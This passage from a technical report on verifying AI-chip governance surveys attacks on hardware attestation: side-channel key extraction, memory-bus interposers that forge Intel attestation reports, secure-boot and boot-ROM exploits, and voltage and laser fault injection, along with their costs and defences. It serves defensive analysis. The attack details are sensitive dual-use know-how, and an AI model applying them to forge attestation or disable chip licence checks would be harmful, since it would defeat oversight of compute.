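Some leaks can be measured with software alone, without a probe. In 2019, *TPM-FAIL* reported that the time two Trusted Platform Modules took to sign depended on secret data. The researchers recovered a key from Intel's firmware version in under two minutes, after about 1,300 observations, and one from a certified STMicroelectronics chip after fewer than 40,000. Software can measure how long a whole signature takes, whereas Roche had to record the chip's emissions to see timing variations between steps within a signature. His result five years later shows that a chip with a variable running time could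 still pass certification.

### Post-quantum signatures

Chipmakers are now adding signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers, mainly ML-DSA. Saarinen attributes the hurry to US rules that require such algorithms in new products for national security systems from January 2027. Engineers have had less time to learn how the new schemes leak than they have had with ECDSA.

Much of the public research concerns Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips whose developers include AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Caliptra also matters for governance because, as Ansari notes, the flexHEG designers recommend either it or OpenTitan, a similar open design, for their guarantee processor.

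Caliptra makes ML-DSA signatures in a circuit called Adams Bridge. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked an unprotected version from late 2024, running on an FPGA, and recovered parts of the secret key from 10,000 recordings. Earlier attacks on comparable hardware had needed between 50,000 and 350,000. A safety feature that cleared the circuit's registers to erase secrets helped them, because when a new value replaces zeros, the number of bits that change equals the number of ones in that value.

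Software on a simple processor can leak far more. *Zirah* (2026) cites an attack that used 157 recordings to recover one of the many numbers in the secret key of ML-DSA running on a microcontroller.

Microsoft's engineers have since added protections to Adams Bridge. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests with up to a million recordings found no leakage in the average signal of the critical circuits. But Saarinen, an outside researcher, simulated the May 2025 version and found a strong leak at the start of signing, when the circuit loads the key in unprotected form. He cautioned that the leak doesn't necessarily make key recovery practical, because Adams Bridge moves many bits at once and an attacker learns little about each.

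In *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) examined another defence, which shuffles the order of operations, and found only 64 possible orders in each layer of the calculation. A protected part of the circuit also failed their simulated leakage test, though this may be because the test period included an unprotected stage. Neither Saarinen nor Iskander and Kirah recovered a key from the protected design.

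### Masking and its price

Masking, the main protection, splits each secret into random shares. To mask a bit x, the chip picks a random bit r and works with r and x XOR r, where XOR gives 1 if the two bits differ. Each share alone is random, so an attacker has to combine the leaks from both. If each share correlates with the measurements at ρ, the combination correlates at roughly ρ², and the number of recordings needed grows as 1/ρ⁴. At ρ = 0.01, the attacker needs about 2.5 billion recordings instead of 250,000. For comparison, Bottinelli and Bos (2015), in *Computational Aspects of Correlation Power Analysis*, wrote that attacks on protected devices often involved many millions of recordings.

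This holds only if the shares stay separate throughout the calculation and the random numbers are good. Masking only part of a calculation gives much less protection. When Iskander and Kirah simulated ML-KEM, a key-exchange scheme that Adams Bridge also supports, masking three middle layers added 43 percent overhead but raised the number of measurements needed for full recovery only about sevenfold.

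Full masking makes circuits larger and computation slower. *Building an Efficient Side-Channel-Resilient Post-Quantum Root-of-Trust Design*, an Electronic Design article by engineers working on OpenTitan, reports that masking a simple logic gate can make it 10 to 20 times larger. Masked ML-DSA in software can run more than ten times slower than the unprotected version. In the engineers' preliminary measurements, dedicated circuits for the slowest steps reduced the slowdown to two to four times.

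Masking would take up little of an AI accelerator's area or time. Saarinen gives the area of the partly masked Adams Bridge as 0.114 square millimetres in a 5-nanometre process, while a large AI die covers about 800 square millimetres. Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues report 61 microseconds per signature, so even a fourfold slowdown would barely affect a chip that signs a few reports an hour. The area would matter more in designs that spread thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip, but those blocks don't need masking because they hold only a public key.

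Designers can also weaken the signal before it gets out. Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes the IBM 4758, an early-2000s security module for banks, which had solid aluminium shielding and a filter on its power supply. The shielding sat inside the tamper-sensing membrane so that nobody could cut a slot in it to act as an antenna. Shielding an AI chip this way depends on an enclosure that detects entry, because an owner who can remove the shield without consequences recovers the signal.

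### Using each key less often

Correlation attacks need many operations with the same key, so limiting those operations can also protect a chip. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) describes attacks on ML-KEM that assume the attacker can send any number of messages to a device that keeps the same key. The table applies the 25/ρ² estimate to an unmasked chip, first at Adams Bridge's full speed and then at one signature a minute.

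| Correlation ρ | Recordings needed | Signing time at full speed | Time at one signature a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.15 seconds | 1.7 days |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 15 seconds | 174 days |
| 0.001 | 25 million | 25 minutes | 48 years |

A rate limit on signatures relies on the chip's clock, which the owner may try to speed up. A fixed lifetime limit needs only a counter, but the chip can no longer report once it reaches that limit. Roche needed only 40 signatures, so neither limit would have stopped him.

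Renewing the reporting key reduces use of the permanent key without restricting reports. The H100 already does this in part, since its fused identity key certifies a new reporting key at each full reset. An attacker who wants the identity key has to restart the chip for every recording. If a restart takes a minute, the last column of the table applies. Adams Bridge generates a new ML-DSA key in 26 microseconds, so the main overhead is issuing, sending and checking the extra certificates.

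If every chip has a different key, measuring many chips at once doesn't speed up the theft of any one key, but an attacker can still practice on spare chips. Lee and colleagues describe attacks that train a neural network on recordings from an identical device and then need far fewer recordings from the target. The owner of a governed chip could record a spare while it signs, open it to read its key, and use that key to label the recordings for training.

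### What a stolen key buys

A thief who has a chip's device key can forge reports that the chip is running approved firmware or has done little work, whatever it is really doing. The thief cannot use that key to remove a limit built into the chip, because the chip checks licences with the provider's public key. An owner who wants to do forbidden work still needs an accelerator that will run it, such as an unregistered one or one with its controls disabled.

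If every chip has its own key, an owner who wants to forge reports for 10,000 chips has to repeat the measurements 10,000 times, as Roche had to for each new key. At an hour per chip, that would take about 14 months on one test bench, or six weeks on ten. If the chips share a key, the owner only has to extract it once.

Roche notes that a cloned YubiKey works until its legitimate user revokes it. With a governed chip, the legitimate user is the thief and has no reason to report the theft, so the verifier must detect it through inconsistent reports or an inspection. Revoking the stolen key affects only one chip if the key is unique, but if it is shared, revocation also cuts off every honest owner whose chip uses it. The thief can also sign false reports with earlier dates, which makes old reports doubtful. The verifier can still rely on reports it received and stored before the theft, if it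 can determine when the theft happened.

Expiring certificates limit how long an undetected thief can use a stolen key, but only if renewal requires something the thief lacks. A thief who has copied only a temporary reporting key loses access when its certificate expires. One who has copied the identity key can certify new reporting keys indefinitely, unless the verifier also requires a periodic physical check of the chip.

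## What did attacks on the memory bus show about attested servers?

Attestation on today's AI servers involves two chips, usually an Nvidia GPU and the Intel or AMD host processor that its confidential mode depends on. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing clusters, describes the processor as the trust anchor. The processor signs a report on the software in a virtual machine (an isolated software computer; one server can run many), the GPU signs a report on itself, and the verifier checks both. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processor's part of this process, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment and did not require opening a chip.

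The protected area of a processor is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. A server processor cannot hold all of its working data on the die, so it keeps most of the data in memory modules that plug into sockets on the circuit board. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it over the memory bus to these modules.

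### Why the encryption was weak

The encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026). Someone watching the bus cannot decrypt anything directly but can see when a value recurs. If they know which values a program writes at one moment, they can pair each value with its ciphertext and recognise it later. Someone who can also write to the memory can put an old ciphertext back, and the processor will decrypt it to the old value.

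Intel's first version of SGX, for PCs, mixed a number that changed at every write into the encryption, so that writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext. It protected only a few hundred megabytes. Servers have to encrypt terabytes, and at that size this scheme slows the machine down badly. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the move to servers also removed the protections against altered and replayed data.

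### Three attacks with improvised hardware

In all three attacks, the researchers put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. This is a different part from the interposer inside an accelerator's package.

The Battering RAM board makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can use an unprotected address to reach the ciphertext behind a protected one. A team at KU Leuven built it for less than 50 euros. The same team had created such duplicate addresses in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that the new board evades the check for duplicates that runs when the server starts.

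WireTap and TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company, only observe traffic on the memory bus. Their main target was the key that signs Intel's attestation reports. Intel signs with ECDSA, so the researchers, like Roche, tried to recover the secret number used to make a signature. While signing, the processor fills a small table with intermediate values, then uses them in an order that depends on the secret number. The researchers recorded each entry's ciphertext as the table filled, then recognised the entries when they came up again. TEE.fail needed only one signature. The usual defence against timing attacks, writing the signing code to take the same time for every key, does not hide the repeated ciphertexts.

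| Attack | Memory type | Protections defeated | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

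Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for equipment to tap a memory bus, but they used tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated second-hand logic analysers, which record digital signals. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap team had suggested faster memory buses as one possible defence. A month later, TEE.fail succeeded on DDR5, which is faster than DDR4. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which an owner already does.

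Accounts differ on how long the attacks take. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives less than 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. The press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* gives three minutes for TEE.fail. Both attacks are far quicker than Roche's, which took about a day of analysis per key. They suit a covert attacker, who can remove the board after extracting the key. An inspector who arrives later would find an ordinary server with its memory modules in their sockets.

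TEE.fail took keys that ordinary encryption software was using inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor, but it did not obtain AMD's own attestation key. AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from malicious software on the server, but not from a probe on the memory bus.

### Forged and borrowed reports

Chuang and colleagues could use the Intel key to sign reports for software running with no protection. The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date, so the forged reports received the same rating. The Ritual engineer's essay describes a forged report that passed at the highest trust level even though its software measurements were nonsense. The forger can also use another manufacturer's processor.

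The attack did not require a key from an Nvidia GPU, and nobody extracted one. A GPU's report identifies its firmware and driver, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes, but it did not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. The researchers could therefore present a valid report from a GPU in a different computer alongside a forged Intel report. The verifier's fresh random number does not prevent this, because the attacker can forward the number to the other GPU and return its answer. The researchers used this method to run a programming tool and a chat interface for a language model without TEE protection, and both passed Nvidia's check. They noted that they did not have to own a GPU. The weakness affected the H100, H200, B100 and B200.

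The forged report does more damage to governance than the borrowed one, because workload attestation on such a server relies on the processor to identify what software ran. An owner with the Intel key could certify a small, permitted training run while the machine ran something else.

A borrowed GPU report is accurate, but it describes another GPU. A verifier that records GPU identities can detect when one GPU's reports are used for two machines, or when a registered GPU stops reporting. But it cannot tell what any of the GPUs is running, because nothing ties the GPU to the software described in the processor's report. A location check would not help much either, since the GPU that supplied the report could be in the next rack.

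Nvidia could have the GPU sign an identifier for the virtual machine connected to it, which would force the attacker to connect a real GPU. But an attacker who holds an Intel key could still use that GPU with any software.

Each Intel key belongs to one processor, so an owner who wants to forge reports for every server has to extract keys from all of them. At eight GPUs per server, 10,000 GPUs need 1,250 servers. If each server took 15 minutes, one team would need about 13 days of continuous work to extract the keys, plus the time to install and remove the board. An attacker who wants a secret that all the servers share doesn't have to repeat the extraction. Secret Network, a blockchain that processes encrypted transactions, gave all its nodes the same master key, and the researchers showed that they could obtain it by compromising one server.

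### The exclusion of physical attacks

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that attacks of this type are outside the scope of the company's protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the encryption engine in existing processors with an update, and told the press that fuller protection would make servers significantly more expensive to own and run.

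Nvidia replied that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs, but TEE.fail had already defeated TDX. Placing a board in a memory socket is the kind of "basic physical attack" that Nvidia's H100 paper covers. However, Intel or AMD is responsible for protecting the host's memory, and both exclude such attacks. A buyer who reads only Nvidia's paper could easily think the whole server was covered.

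The exclusion makes some sense for cloud computing. A customer who doubts the software on a server may still trust Google's guards to keep strangers away from it. In June 2025, before the attacks, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* pointed out that customers were relying on this protection without being able to check it, because an attestation does not identify the machine's operator. Much of the response since has been to supply that information. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). By September 2026, according to Sakurai, Intel was shipping it with its attestation software. Sakurai's own TEE Anchor does much the same for several manufacturers' processors and adds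 only a few milliseconds to each check.

These endorsements stop an outsider with their own server from posing as a cloud company. They don't help when the owner is the suspect, because the owner would be signing for its own machines and employing the guards. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the endorsing organisation's hardware, but they are the main threat to a governed chip in a state's own data centre.

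An inspectorate could perhaps sign instead of the owner, since Intel's format allows the two to differ. Its signature would show that the machine was in order on the day of the visit. Intel's tool makes an endorsement valid for five years by default, and the attack takes minutes, so the inspectorate would also need a way to keep the server closed between visits. Proof of Cloud, an alliance formed by several blockchain projects, already sends people to confirm which processors a provider has. The Ritual engineer writes in an essay that checking one processor at a time does not scale.

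Blockchain networks are the closest commercial parallel to governance, because many of them let unknown operators join with only a valid attestation, even though users have money at stake. According to the same essay, every network that responded publicly to the attacks either started requiring approval for operators or already did.

### What the attacks did not reach

All three attacks depended on removable memory modules. An accelerator's main memory is inside its package, next to the compute dies, with no socket between them. To insert a device there, an attacker would have to take the package apart and reassemble it in working order, which is closer to the invasive work of a failure-analysis laboratory than to simple work with hand tools. The attacks are therefore weak evidence about the security of a licence check or meter built entirely into the accelerator. They matter for any function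 that relies on the host processor, which includes most of those commercially available now.

The attacks also suggest that flexHEG's guarantee processor should keep its keys and counters on the die. If it needs external memory, it probably needs so little that it can use the stronger encryption Intel used on PCs. For existing servers, TEE.fail suggests adding a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of sensitive data so that ciphertexts stop repeating. This doubles the memory the data takes up and requires programmers to rewrite their software.

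Keeping a key off the memory bus is not enough to protect it, though. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software-only attack that an owner could run on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The attack exploited flaws in how the chip decrypts firmware and controls access to its fuses to extract the secret seed from which it derives its attestation keys.

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that commercial attestation fell substantially short of what governance would need against a state with physical access, but that the gap was narrowing. It seems to have narrowed little for Intel and AMD servers. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

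### Nvidia's rack-scale encryption

Nvidia has made the largest change. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, and Nvidia says that confidential computing extends across all of it. According to StorageReview (2026), the rack encrypts data on every bus. The CPUs are Nvidia's own Vera chips, so the GPUs no longer depend on Intel or AMD for the CPU half of the attestation. Because Nvidia controls both halves, it is better placed to bind the CPU and GPU reports together.

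Encrypting every bus does not by itself stop this kind of attack, because Intel and AMD also encrypted the data on the buses that the researchers tapped. Protection depends on whether the same data still gives the same ciphertext, and whether the processor detects altered or replayed data. Each Vera processor has 1.5 terabytes of memory outside the chip, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Intel gave up its stronger encryption to cover about that much memory. Vera uses LPDDR5x memory instead of DDR4 or DDR5, so an attacker would need new equipment, but the TEE.fail team's experience suggests that the equipment may cost less than people expect.

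No physical attack on Vera Rubin seems to have been published as of December 2026. This is weak evidence that it resists such attacks, since the system is new and few university laboratories can buy a rack to experiment on. For comparison, TEE.fail appeared almost three years after Intel's first DDR5 server processors went on sale in January 2023.

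## Can the owner make the chip run unauthorised or outdated firmware?

The attacks on the memory bus produced false reports about a server but did not change the accelerator's own firmware. An owner who can replace that firmware gains more. In the designs that manufacturers could deploy soonest, firmware would count the chip's work, check its licence and slow the chip down when the licence runs out. Replacement firmware could omit all three functions.

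Secure boot should reject firmware without a valid signature, but an owner has four ways around it. The owner can exploit a bug in the signed firmware, or in the code that checks it, to take control of the chip by sending it malicious data. They can load an old version that has a known bug but a signature that is still valid. They can steal the manufacturer's signing key, or get someone who holds it to sign firmware they shouldn't. Finally, they can use fault injection, which means briefly disturbing the chip to cause an error the owner can exploit. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot is a voltage drop timed to the signature check.

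Even if a processor checks its firmware correctly, an attacker can swap in different code before it runs. *Understanding RP2350's security features*, a white paper from the small-computer maker Raspberry Pi, describes an attacker who connects two memory chips to a processor. The processor checks genuine firmware on one chip, and the attacker then switches it to the other, which holds unsigned code. A processor can avoid this problem by copying the firmware into its own memory before checking it, then running that same copy.

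If a signing key is stolen, every chip of the same model will accept whatever the thief signs. Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept an update only if enough parties, named in advance, have approved it. If three of five parties must sign, a thief needs three keys. But under a treaty, a state with a veto could block an update that fixes a flaw it was exploiting. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that updates could change the rules for approving later updates, so one bad update could permanently remove the safeguard.

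### Version counters

Rollback protection needs a minimum version number that can only increase. Chips often store this number in fuses, which they cannot restore once burnt. If the number is the count of burnt fuses, the chip burns another fuse when it accepts a newer security version and then refuses anything older.

The anti-rollback counter stops an owner from going back to old firmware, but it doesn't make them install new firmware. An owner who learns that version 7 has a useful bug can refuse version 8, and the counter will stay at 7. A governance scheme has to force the update in some other way, for example with expiring licences that the provider renews only for chips running current firmware. The manufacturer also has to raise the counter with every serious fix. It may hesitate to do so, because a customer whose servers crash under the new version can't go back to the old one.

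AMD instead tied each processor's attestation key to its firmware version. For version v, the processor takes a secret stored in its fuses and hashes it 255 − v times, using a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Firmware at version 10 therefore gets the result of 245 hashes. It can hash once more to get the secret for version 9, but it can't work backwards to the one for version 11. If someone steals a key through a firmware flaw, AMD can fix the flaw and raise the version, and verifiers can then reject the old key. The full scheme repeats this for several firmware components.

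Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, used fault injection to get around AMD's version-specific keys. They made the processor accept their own firmware, which they had labelled version 255. The boot code hashes the chip's secrets 255 minus the version number times, so it gave their firmware the unhashed secrets. From these they could derive valid keys for every version on that chip, including versions AMD had not yet released, so AMD could not shut them out by raising the version number.

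### Flaws in code that nobody can change

The first check at start-up runs from the boot ROM, read-only memory that the manufacturer builds into the silicon. Neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can change this code afterwards, so flaws in it cannot be patched.

Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in Nintendo's Switch console, had a flaw of this kind. *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) traced it to a recovery mode that accepts commands over USB. When a connected computer requested a status report, the boot ROM copied as many bytes as the computer had specified, even if the report was only two bytes long. The excess overwrote the memory that determined which code the processor ran next. This let the attacker's code run before the chip had blocked access to the secrets in its fuses.

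The attack needed a cable, a computer and a small program, and Temkin believed that it worked on every Tegra chip released before the X2. Manufacturers could patch the boot ROM through fuses, but only until they locked each device for sale. According to MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, only newly manufactured consoles could get a fix. Keeping the bug secret would not have helped for long. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* describes it as so obvious that several people had found it independently, and Temkin reported that one group planned to sell an exploit.

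The next generation, the Tegra X2, did not have that bug but had a different one. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, presented by Katze in December 2025, describes an unpatchable flaw in the USB recovery mode of every Tegra X2. Katze had started in mid-2024, after Magic Leap disabled the activation servers that its headsets needed. The flaw can also be exploited on the computers in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5. A mandatory activation server is much like a licence scheme for AI chips, and a private individual defeated this one within about 18 months.

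Nvidia's graphics cards have had an on-die security processor to block unauthorised firmware since the GeForce 900 series. TechPowerUp (2023) reported on two independently written programs that got around its restrictions. On cards up to the RTX 20 series, the programs bypassed the signature check, so owners could modify the firmware freely. On newer cards, including the RTX 4090, they bypassed only the check that the firmware matched the card's manufacturer, so owners could load another company's firmware, but it still had to be genuine.

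That smaller success also matters for governance. Suppose a manufacturer sells one chip in two versions, with a licence check for export and without one at home. If both versions accept the same signatures, the owner of an exported chip can avoid the check by installing a copy of the domestic firmware. To prevent this, the signature has to cover the chip type, or even the individual chip, and the chip itself has to enforce the match. The 2023 tools were for consumer cards. Nvidia's data-centre chips also require signed firmware, and public reports of anyone bypassing that requirement on an H100 or a later model are hard to find.

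### Faults during the check

AMD's server processors contain a small security processor that starts first and acts as the root of trust. It reads a public key from a memory chip on the circuit board, compares the key's hash with a copy in the boot ROM, and uses the key to check the rest of the firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels put their own public key in the memory chip and briefly lowered the voltage during the comparison so that the processor would accept it. Their equipment cost about $42, and they did not need to open the processor's package.

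Fewer than one attempt in 500 succeeded, even after tuning, but a failure only meant restarting the chip, so the equipment could make about 1,100 attempts an hour without supervision. The average wait for a success was between 14 and 47 minutes, depending on the processor. The attack worked on Zen 1 to Zen 3, all three generations that then supported AMD's encrypted virtual machines. A server with modified firmware could still produce attestation reports that passed verification, because the reports measured the customer's virtual machine and did not reveal the change to AMD's firmware.

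AMD acknowledged the findings in 2021 but made no official statement about them. The software-only attack of May 2026 can steal attestation keys from Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server processor, without a voltage fault.

Raspberry Pi publicly tested the fault defences of its RP2350, a processor that costs about a dollar. The chip has detectors for voltage disturbances and a coprocessor that adds random delays and checks that the steps of the boot code run in order. In August 2024 the company offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four successful attacks, and the company paid $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security firm it had hired separately, found a fifth.

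The detectors failed for different reasons. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Security through Transparency* that Raspberry Pi had calibrated them for the chip's normal clock speed, but the USB recovery code ran on a slower clock. Muench used a voltage fault to skip one instruction in the recovery code, and the chip ran unsigned code. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses, which disturb such a small area that a detector elsewhere on the chip may not trigger. Kévin Courdesses fired a laser at the back of the die just before the chip computed the hash for the signature check. The chip then hashed different data that had a valid signature, and ran his unsigned firmware.

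Cullen exploited a defence in the RP2350, which read a known value from its fuse memory alongside its security settings to detect power failures. When Cullen cut the memory's power at the right moment, the chip used that known value as its settings, which switched debugging back on. The remaining prize-winning attack, by the security firm IOActive, was invasive and used a focused ion beam to read fuse memory. So far, it only reveals whether at least one bit in each pair is a 1.

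Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how effective its detectors were, how hard it is to inject several faults, and how much laser attacks cost. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* had reported that commercial laser stations cost up to $150,000 and described a home-built one that cost about $500. Time was a bigger obstacle than money for Muench, who spent several months on his attack and ran into many dead ends.

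In June 2026, Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reported a result similar to the one on the dollar chip, but on a chip designed to protect secrets, with built-in laser detectors. The team, which works for a cryptocurrency wallet maker, first succeeded about a month after starting. One laser pulse made the chip store modified firmware and another made it run that firmware. Getting both to work took about an hour on average, and at some positions on the die the pulses set off no alarm. The researchers had first practised on a sample with the detectors switched off, and the owner of a governed chip might not be able to get such a sample.

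### From one chip to every chip

| Case | Equipment | Work on each further device |
|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1 (2018) | USB cable and computer | Connect it and run the program |
| AMD security processor (2021) | About $42 | Wire the circuit board and wait for a successful fault at each start |
| Nvidia consumer cards (2023) | Software only | Run the program |
| RP2350 laser attack (2025) | Home-built laser | Grind away part of the package and time the pulse |
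| TROPIC01 (2026) | Laser laboratory | Open the package and inject faults for about an hour |

The flaws in the Tegra and the graphics cards were class breaks: once someone had written the program, an unskilled person could use it to free the next device. A state could copy such a program to every data centre it owns or share it with an ally. The program need not leave a trace, because code that enters a chip's memory at start-up disappears when the power goes off. An owner could therefore restart the chips before an inspection and present them running genuine firmware. Invasive attacks, by contrast, take laboratory work on every chip, which limits how many an owner can free.

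Fault injection also takes work on every chip, but one success can lead to a class break. Katze used a fault to copy the boot ROM from a single Tegra X2 development kit, then found a flaw in that code that works on every Tegra X2. Buhren and Krachenfels used a fault to decrypt AMD's Zen 3 firmware, which AMD supplies only in encrypted form. Designers can't dismiss faults on the grounds that they affect one chip at a time, and should assume that an attacker will eventually read any code or secret that all the chips share.

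### Reducing bugs and surviving faults

Formal verification offers the best protection against bugs. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that it does so for every possible input. Trying to prove that the Tegra's boot ROM never copied more data than it had would have exposed Temkin's bug before manufacture. The method suits short programs, and designers can shorten boot code by leaving out features. Recovery and update modes would be good first candidates for removal, since both Tegra attacks, two of the RP2350 attacks and the attack on TROPIC01 used them. Without a recovery mode, though, a failed update may leave an expensive accelerator useless.

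A proof about a program holds only if the processor executes every instruction, which a fault can prevent. Designers therefore repeat important checks. If each fault attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who must defeat two independent checks during the same startup succeeds with probability p². On AMD's Zen 3 processor, p was 0.129 percent after tuning. At 1,100 attempts an hour, defeating one check would take about 40 minutes on average, and defeating two would take about three weeks.

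The gain depends on both faults being hard to inject. Tropic Square, which makes TROPIC01, responded to the laser attack by proposing to disable the chip's update mode. Ledger Donjon then needed an extra fault to get back into that mode, but this fault worked almost 90 percent of the time, and the whole attack still took less than an hour. Redundant code is also hard to write. Keysight, which sells fault-injection equipment, reports in its *Security Highlight* (2025) that 20 lines of code can easily contain 20 places where a fault would help an attacker. TROPIC01 compares results twice when it makes a signature, but its boot ROM compared them only once when checking a signature.

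Limiting failed attempts might help more. AMD's processor let Buhren and Krachenfels make unlimited attempts. If it had locked itself permanently after 100 failures, an attacker with the same success rate would have freed about 12 chips in every 100 and lost the other 88, and would have risked losing those 12 at every restart. Such losses would defeat an attempt to free a fleet but would hardly hinder an attacker who wanted a single key. The chip would have to record each attempt before making the check, because otherwise the attacker could cut the power before a failure was recorded. It would also have to tolerate ordinary power failures.

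Detectors can use the same lockout, but they miss some faults. Hextree found that the RP2350's detectors, even at their most sensitive setting, missed enough voltage faults to make an attack feasible. An Nvidia patent describes a design in which circuits with separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels thought this design was promising but warned that some disturbances might still go undetected. The design also does not address lasers.

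Hardware can also limit what unauthorised firmware does. The TROPIC01 chip keeps its most sensitive secrets in a separate block that the main processor can't read. After taking over the processor, Ledger Donjon spent a month trying to reach that block and failed. Tropic Square later found a way in, and the researchers, knowing that one existed, then found one too. Isolation delayed the attack, which helps if the manufacturer can use that time to repair the chip.

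Updates can fix ordinary firmware, but fixing a boot ROM usually requires new chips. Raspberry Pi fixed four of the five RP2350 attacks within about a year by changing the chip's wiring layers, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. By then the company had sold more than half a million circuit boards with the chip. Owners of older chips can block two of the attacks by changing settings, but an owner who wants to attack the chip won't change them.

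Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra let outsiders look for these mistakes before rival states come to depend on the chip. They also help attackers. Ledger Donjon read TROPIC01's published code to work out where a single fault might be enough. Openness still seems better for a governed chip, because a state laboratory can extract hidden code anyway, while the other parties to a treaty would have no other good way to check the code. Ansari notes that the flexHEG plan to use one of these designs still has a single point of failure, because it relies on a single guarantee processor.

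### AI systems that find flaws

AI systems can now search code for exploitable flaws, and a boot ROM is short enough to search thoroughly. If that search costs about as much as a few hours of an engineer's time, an attacker's main expense may be extracting the code, which an open design makes unnecessary. Auditors can run the same search, but they benefit most before manufacture, when a designer can still fix what they find. A boot ROM flaw found once the chips are in data centres is useful mainly to the attacker.

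Flaws in updatable firmware are less serious because the manufacturer can fix them on chips already in use. The licence provider can then refuse to renew licences for chips running the old version, but this works only if the flaw doesn't let the owner bypass the licence check.

### Signature schemes fixed in silicon

All of these defences rely on signatures that nobody can forge. If someone could calculate a manufacturer's private key from its public key, they could sign firmware for every chip that accepts that key, without exploiting a bug, inducing a fault or stealing anything. A large enough quantum computer could do this to ECDSA, the signature scheme used in many current chips. Ansari describes a proposed off-switch made of thousands of small blocks, each with its own ECDSA circuit and a public key that is set during manufacture. A firmware update could not move those blocks to another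 scheme.

The obvious replacement, ML-DSA, relies on the difficulty of certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, published ML-DSA as a standard in August 2024. Mathematicians have studied these lattice problems for less time than the problem behind ECDSA, so a better attack could still appear after a chip is in use.

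Older signature schemes are still the more urgent problem, and US rules require new products for national security systems to use post-quantum schemes from January 2027. A boot ROM designed in 2026 may still be checking signatures in the 2030s, and its signature scheme, unlike a website's, can't be changed with a software update.

A designer who can't predict which scheme will fail can require two signatures of different kinds and reject firmware unless both are valid. A chip that accepts either signature alone is only as strong as the weaker scheme. Hash-based signatures would pair well with ML-DSA, because they depend on a hash function rather than on lattices. They are larger, and some types allow only a limited number of signatures per key. These drawbacks hardly matter to a manufacturer that signs firmware a few times a year, but they could matter to a regulator that issues monthly licences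 for a million chips.

Chips already in use can gain only part of this protection. An update can make their firmware check for a second signature on everything it loads later, but the boot ROM will still accept any first-stage firmware with a valid signature under the old scheme. If that scheme fails, the owner can remove the new check by replacing the first-stage firmware.

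## Can a state plant hidden circuits or substitute counterfeit parts?

The attacks discussed so far all start with a genuine chip, built as designed. A state with influence over the supply chain could instead interfere before the chip reaches the data centre. It could plant a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change made to a circuit during design or manufacture, or it could replace the genuine chip with a counterfeit.

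States on both sides of an agreement have reasons to tamper with the chips. A state that will own them wants a way around the limits, while a state that supplies them may want to read a rival's data or shut down its data centres. Each side therefore needs evidence that the other has not tampered with the hardware.

### From the design file to the data centre

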